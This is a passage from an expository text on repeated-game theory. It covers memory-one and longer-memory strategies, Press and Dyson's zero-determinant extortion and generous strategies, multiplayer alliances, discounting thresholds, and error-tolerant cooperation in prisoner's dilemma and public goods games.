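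This makes equilibria easier to check. If the other four players in the public goods game all use the same counting rule, the fifth faces only ten states, one for each combination of their own move and the number of other contributors. There are 1,024 deterministic counting rules, each with two possible opening moves, so a modeller can find every equilibrium in which all five players share such a rule by solving 2,048 small planning problems.

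Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved a related result for two players and average payoffs. If one player has memory one, the opponent can replace any strategy with some memory-one strategy without changing either player's average payoff. We find this strategy by averaging the opponent's behaviour after each outcome over the histories that could have led to it.

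For example, suppose an opponent repeats the sequence C, C, D against a player who always cooperates. The equivalent memory-one strategy cooperates half the time after it has cooperated and always cooperates after it has defected. Both versions defect in a third of all rounds and average 3.67 points per round.

The replacement depends on the strategy it is played against. Against tit for tat, the same C, C, D sequence corresponds to a deterministic rule that defects only after mutual cooperation. Longer memory can therefore still help a player who must use one strategy against several different opponents, as Glynatsi and Knight's tournament experiments showed.

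It also doesn't extend directly to larger groups. Two players with long memories can use old events to coordinate their moves against a third in ways that separate memory-one strategies may be unable to reproduce.

### How one player can control the payoffs

With the strategy (0.8, 0.35, 0.35, 0) from the first example, a player's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

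| Opponent | Player's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Press and Dyson discovered a family of such strategies. The next table shows why this one works. Its third column compares the player's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, with their chance of cooperating next.

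| Outcome | Chance of cooperating next | Change | (Player's payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.8 | −0.2 | −4 |
| CD | 0.35 | −0.65 | −13 |
| DC | 0.35 | +0.35 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change is 0.05 times the number in the last column. Over a long game, the changes must average 0, because the frequency of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column must therefore average 0 too, which gives the three-to-one relation. The relation holds for any strategy the opponent uses, including one with a longer memory.

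Press and Dyson derived this result by setting the determinant of a matrix to zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies. In a game of M rounds, the expected average payoffs can deviate from the three-to-one relation by at most 20/M, or 0.02 after 1,000 rounds.

Other strategies in the family enforce different relations. Tit for tat gives both players the same average. A player who uses (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) fixes the opponent's average at exactly 2, and similar strategies can fix it anywhere from 1 to 3. No player can fix their own average this way.

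An opponent who treats the three-to-one strategy as fixed does best by cooperating in every round, even though this earns only 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher, five-to-one strategy against an opponent who kept making small changes that raised the opponent's own score. In all ten runs they show, the extortionate player reached the highest possible average, 3.94, while the opponent got 1.59.

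An opponent who expects an extortioner to adjust may refuse to cooperate and hold out for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Extortion also fails when two players try it on each other, because both end up defecting forever.

### Less control in larger groups

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended these strategies to any number of players. One player can enforce

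average payoff of the others = s × (player's payoff) + (1 − s) × l

where l is a baseline payoff and s sets how closely the two sides move together. An extortionate strategy uses the payoff from universal defection as its baseline, with s between 0 and 1. The player's gain over that baseline is then 1/s times the others' average gain. A generous strategy uses the payoff from universal cooperation instead, so the player bears more than their share of any shortfall.

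Only some combinations of s and l give probabilities between 0 and 1. In a public goods game with multiplier r, this limits the extortion factor to r(n − 1)/(r(n − 1) − n) when the denominator is positive. For five players and r = 2, the limit is 8/3, and the most extortionate strategy amounts to defecting forever. If j of the others contribute, a permanent defector gets 0.4j and the others average 0.15j, which is a ratio of 8/3.

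A higher multiplier weakens the player's control further, as *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* notes. With five players and a multiplier of r = 4, the largest factor is only about 1.45.

Players can regain control by forming an alliance, in which they all use the same zero-determinant strategy. The relation then holds between the allies' average and the average of everyone else. Hilbe and colleagues' conditions give the following limits for the five-player game with r = 2:

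| Allies | Largest extortion factor | Values at which they can fix the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 3 or 4 | No limit | 0 to 1 |

They also simulated alliances in seven-player groups whose other members used random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over the others, but generous alliances, if large enough, earned more in absolute terms because they avoided long rounds of retaliation. In an experiment they describe, people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, although full cooperation was the best response to both.

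In a simple generous strategy for the five-player game, players contribute in the first round and afterwards contribute with probability 0.25 + 0.15k, where k is the number of players, including themselves, who contributed in the previous round. If everyone follows this rule, they all contribute forever and each get 1 per round.

Suppose one player deviates and contributes in only a share x of rounds. The other four then contribute in 0.625 + 0.375x of rounds on average, so the deviator gets

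1.6(0.625 + 0.375x) − 0.6x = 1.

The deviator gets 1 whatever x is, so nobody has a reason to deviate.

### What discounting does to this control

Discounting makes these relations harder to enforce. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, calculated how patient the players must be. In the public goods game, generous strategies can form an equilibrium, with everyone using the same one, only if

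δ ≥ (n − r)(n − 1)/((n − 1)² + r − 1).

For five players and r = 2, this is 12/17, or about 0.71. The table compares this value with the threshold for grim trigger and shows how control changes as the group grows. The second and third columns assume no discounting.

| Players (r = 2) | Largest extortion factor for one player | Smallest alliance that can fix the others' average | δ for a generous equilibrium | δ for grim trigger |
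|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.495 |

Grim trigger needs less patience because it responds to a defection by defecting immediately and completely. A generous strategy only lowers its chance of contributing, so it spreads a defector's losses over more rounds.

Govaert and Cao also proved that no strategy can guarantee equal payoffs at any δ below 1. For example, a permanent defector playing against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round while the tit-for-tat player gets 0, and with discounting that difference never averages out to zero. The opening move matters for the other strategies too, since an extortionate player must start by defecting and a generous one by cooperating.

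### What short memories leave out

Some equilibria require players to remember more than one round. In the five-player game, two rounds of punishment may deter a moderately patient player when one round would not. But players with deterministic memory-one strategies can't punish for exactly two rounds. Everyone defects in both punishment rounds, so players see the same outcome after each and must respond in the same way.

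Counting the contributors instead of tracking who they were causes a different problem. In the uneven game described earlier, the fifth player gets only 0.15 from each unit and contributes every other round, while the other four always contribute. If the players can see who contributed, one round of memory is enough to follow this schedule and punish anyone who breaks it.

If the players see only the number of contributors, the first player can cheat. Suppose the first player defects in a round when all five should contribute. Players two, three and four each see three other contributors, as they do when the fifth player takes a scheduled break, so they keep contributing. The fifth player can tell that someone defected but can only respond by defecting in the next round, which the schedule already requires. If the first player contributes in that round, play is back on schedule. By cheating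 in every round meant for all five, the first player averages 1.1 instead of 0.8.

### Recovering from mistakes

Memory-one strategies differ in how they handle accidental moves. One accidental defection ends steady cooperation between two players who use grim trigger or tit for tat, but two who use win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round after the accident and then return to cooperation.

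*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) generalised this rule to larger groups and longer memories. Its "all-or-none" strategies cooperate only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected. After one player defects alone, the whole group defects for k rounds and then starts cooperating again.

A defector gains once and then loses the benefit of cooperation for k rounds. Without discounting, all-or-none is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium if k is at least

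(gain from defecting once)/(payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

With Axelrod's payoffs, this ratio is 2/2 = 1, so one round of memory is just enough. The five-player game with r = 2 has a ratio of 0.6, and one round is again enough. With r = 1.2, the ratio is 0.76/0.2 = 3.8, so the players need to remember four rounds.

Mistakes lower the average payoff more in larger groups. Suppose each player makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time, with r = 2 and k = 1. In a group of five, someone makes a mistake in about 5% of rounds, and the average payoff falls only from 1 to 0.94. In a group of 100, someone makes a mistake in most rounds, so the group spends most of the game punishing accidents and the average payoff falls to about 0.37.

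All-or-none is then no longer an equilibrium either. When the group of 100 is about to cooperate, a player who defects gains about 0.96 immediately but loses only about 0.36 in the next round, because someone else's mistake would probably have interrupted cooperation anyway. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* likewise argues that cooperation is difficult in large, error-prone groups because each player has limited control over the others.

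The generous five-player rule is more forgiving of mistakes. After one accidental defection, each player still contributes with probability 0.85, and at the same error rate the group averages 0.96. But a permanent defector would then get about 0.99, slightly more than everyone else gets by following the rule.

### What happens when players remember more

Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds of a two-player donation game. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, with b greater than c. Each move had a 1% chance of error. They looked for strategies that earned more against themselves than any other deterministic two-round strategy could earn against them.

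For benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found 11 such strategies that sustain cooperation. Four are equivalent to the all-or-none strategy that punishes for two rounds. The other seven punish for one round, three of them after a delay.

| Type of strategy | Lowest benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes for two rounds | About 1.53 | 95% |
| Punishes for one round | About 2.04 | 97% |
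| Punishes for one round, after a delay | 2.02 to 2.08 | 95% to 97% |

A longer punishment therefore makes cooperation possible when its benefits are smaller, but each mistake interrupts cooperation for longer. The search also found equilibria without steady cooperation, including 15 strategies that lead to mutual defection and eight that make the pair switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

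The researchers then simulated populations of 100 players in which more successful strategies tended to spread, testing 10 million new strategies in each run. Cooperation rose sharply once the benefit-to-cost ratio passed 1.5 if players remembered two rounds, but became substantial only above 2 if they remembered one.

These thresholds arise partly because the rule must be deterministic. If players can randomise and don't make mistakes, one round of memory can sustain cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1. One strategy that does this always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b. But such a strategy is easier to undermine because, as with tit for tat, unconditional cooperators can spread and defectors can then invade.

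In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out how forgiving players can be when they remember the opponent's last n moves. They looked for strategies that never defect first and form an equilibrium with full cooperation. They proved that it is enough to compare each candidate with deterministic opponents who react only to their own last n moves, instead of with infinitely many alternatives. There are 16 such opponents for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3.

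In the donation game with n = 2, only two of them matter. One always defects, so the probability of cooperating after two defections can be at most 1 − c/b. The other alternates between cooperation and defection. Every two rounds, this opponent pays c once and gets b with a probability that depends on which of the two moves was the defection. Call the two probabilities p and q. Alternating doesn't beat full cooperation if

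(p + q)b − c ≤ 2(b − c),

so the average of p and q can be at most 1 − c/(2b). With b = 2c, a player can cooperate up to 75% of the time after one recent defection and up to 50% after two.

If a player only counts the opponent's defections, each defection in the last n rounds must lower the player's maximum chance of cooperating by c/(nb). With b = 2c and three rounds of memory, the maximum is 5/6 after one defection, 2/3 after two and 1/2 after three. The resulting equilibria hold even if the opponent can remember more than n rounds.

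Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players with memories of one, two or three rounds. Cooperation was high only when strategies of this kind evolved. Longer memory increased cooperation, but much less if players counted defections without regard to when they happened. The strategies that evolved with two rounds of memory punished a defection in the most recent round more harshly than one in the round before, although the equilibrium conditions are the same for both.

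Rare mistakes leave almost all of these strategies close to equilibrium, so a player can gain very little by deviating. For a fixed error rate, some strategies are known to still sustain cooperation exactly, but whether there are others is an open question.

Strategies that remember three rounds can be still more robust in the two-player game. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate with copies of themselves but never let an opponent come out ahead in the long run. Only a tiny fraction of the deterministic three-round strategies qualify. One of them, CAPRI, can be described in plain language and did well in simulated populations under many conditions.

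*Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* studied public goods games with different numbers of players and lengths of memory, and measured how often cooperative strategies could resist every possible newcomer. They did so most often in small groups with long memories.

Individuals may still not benefit from a longer memory. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, let players with different memory capacities compete. Those who chose from a more complex set of strategies often lost to those with a simpler set, although the group did best when everyone used the complex one. Choosing how much to remember can therefore become a social dilemma itself.
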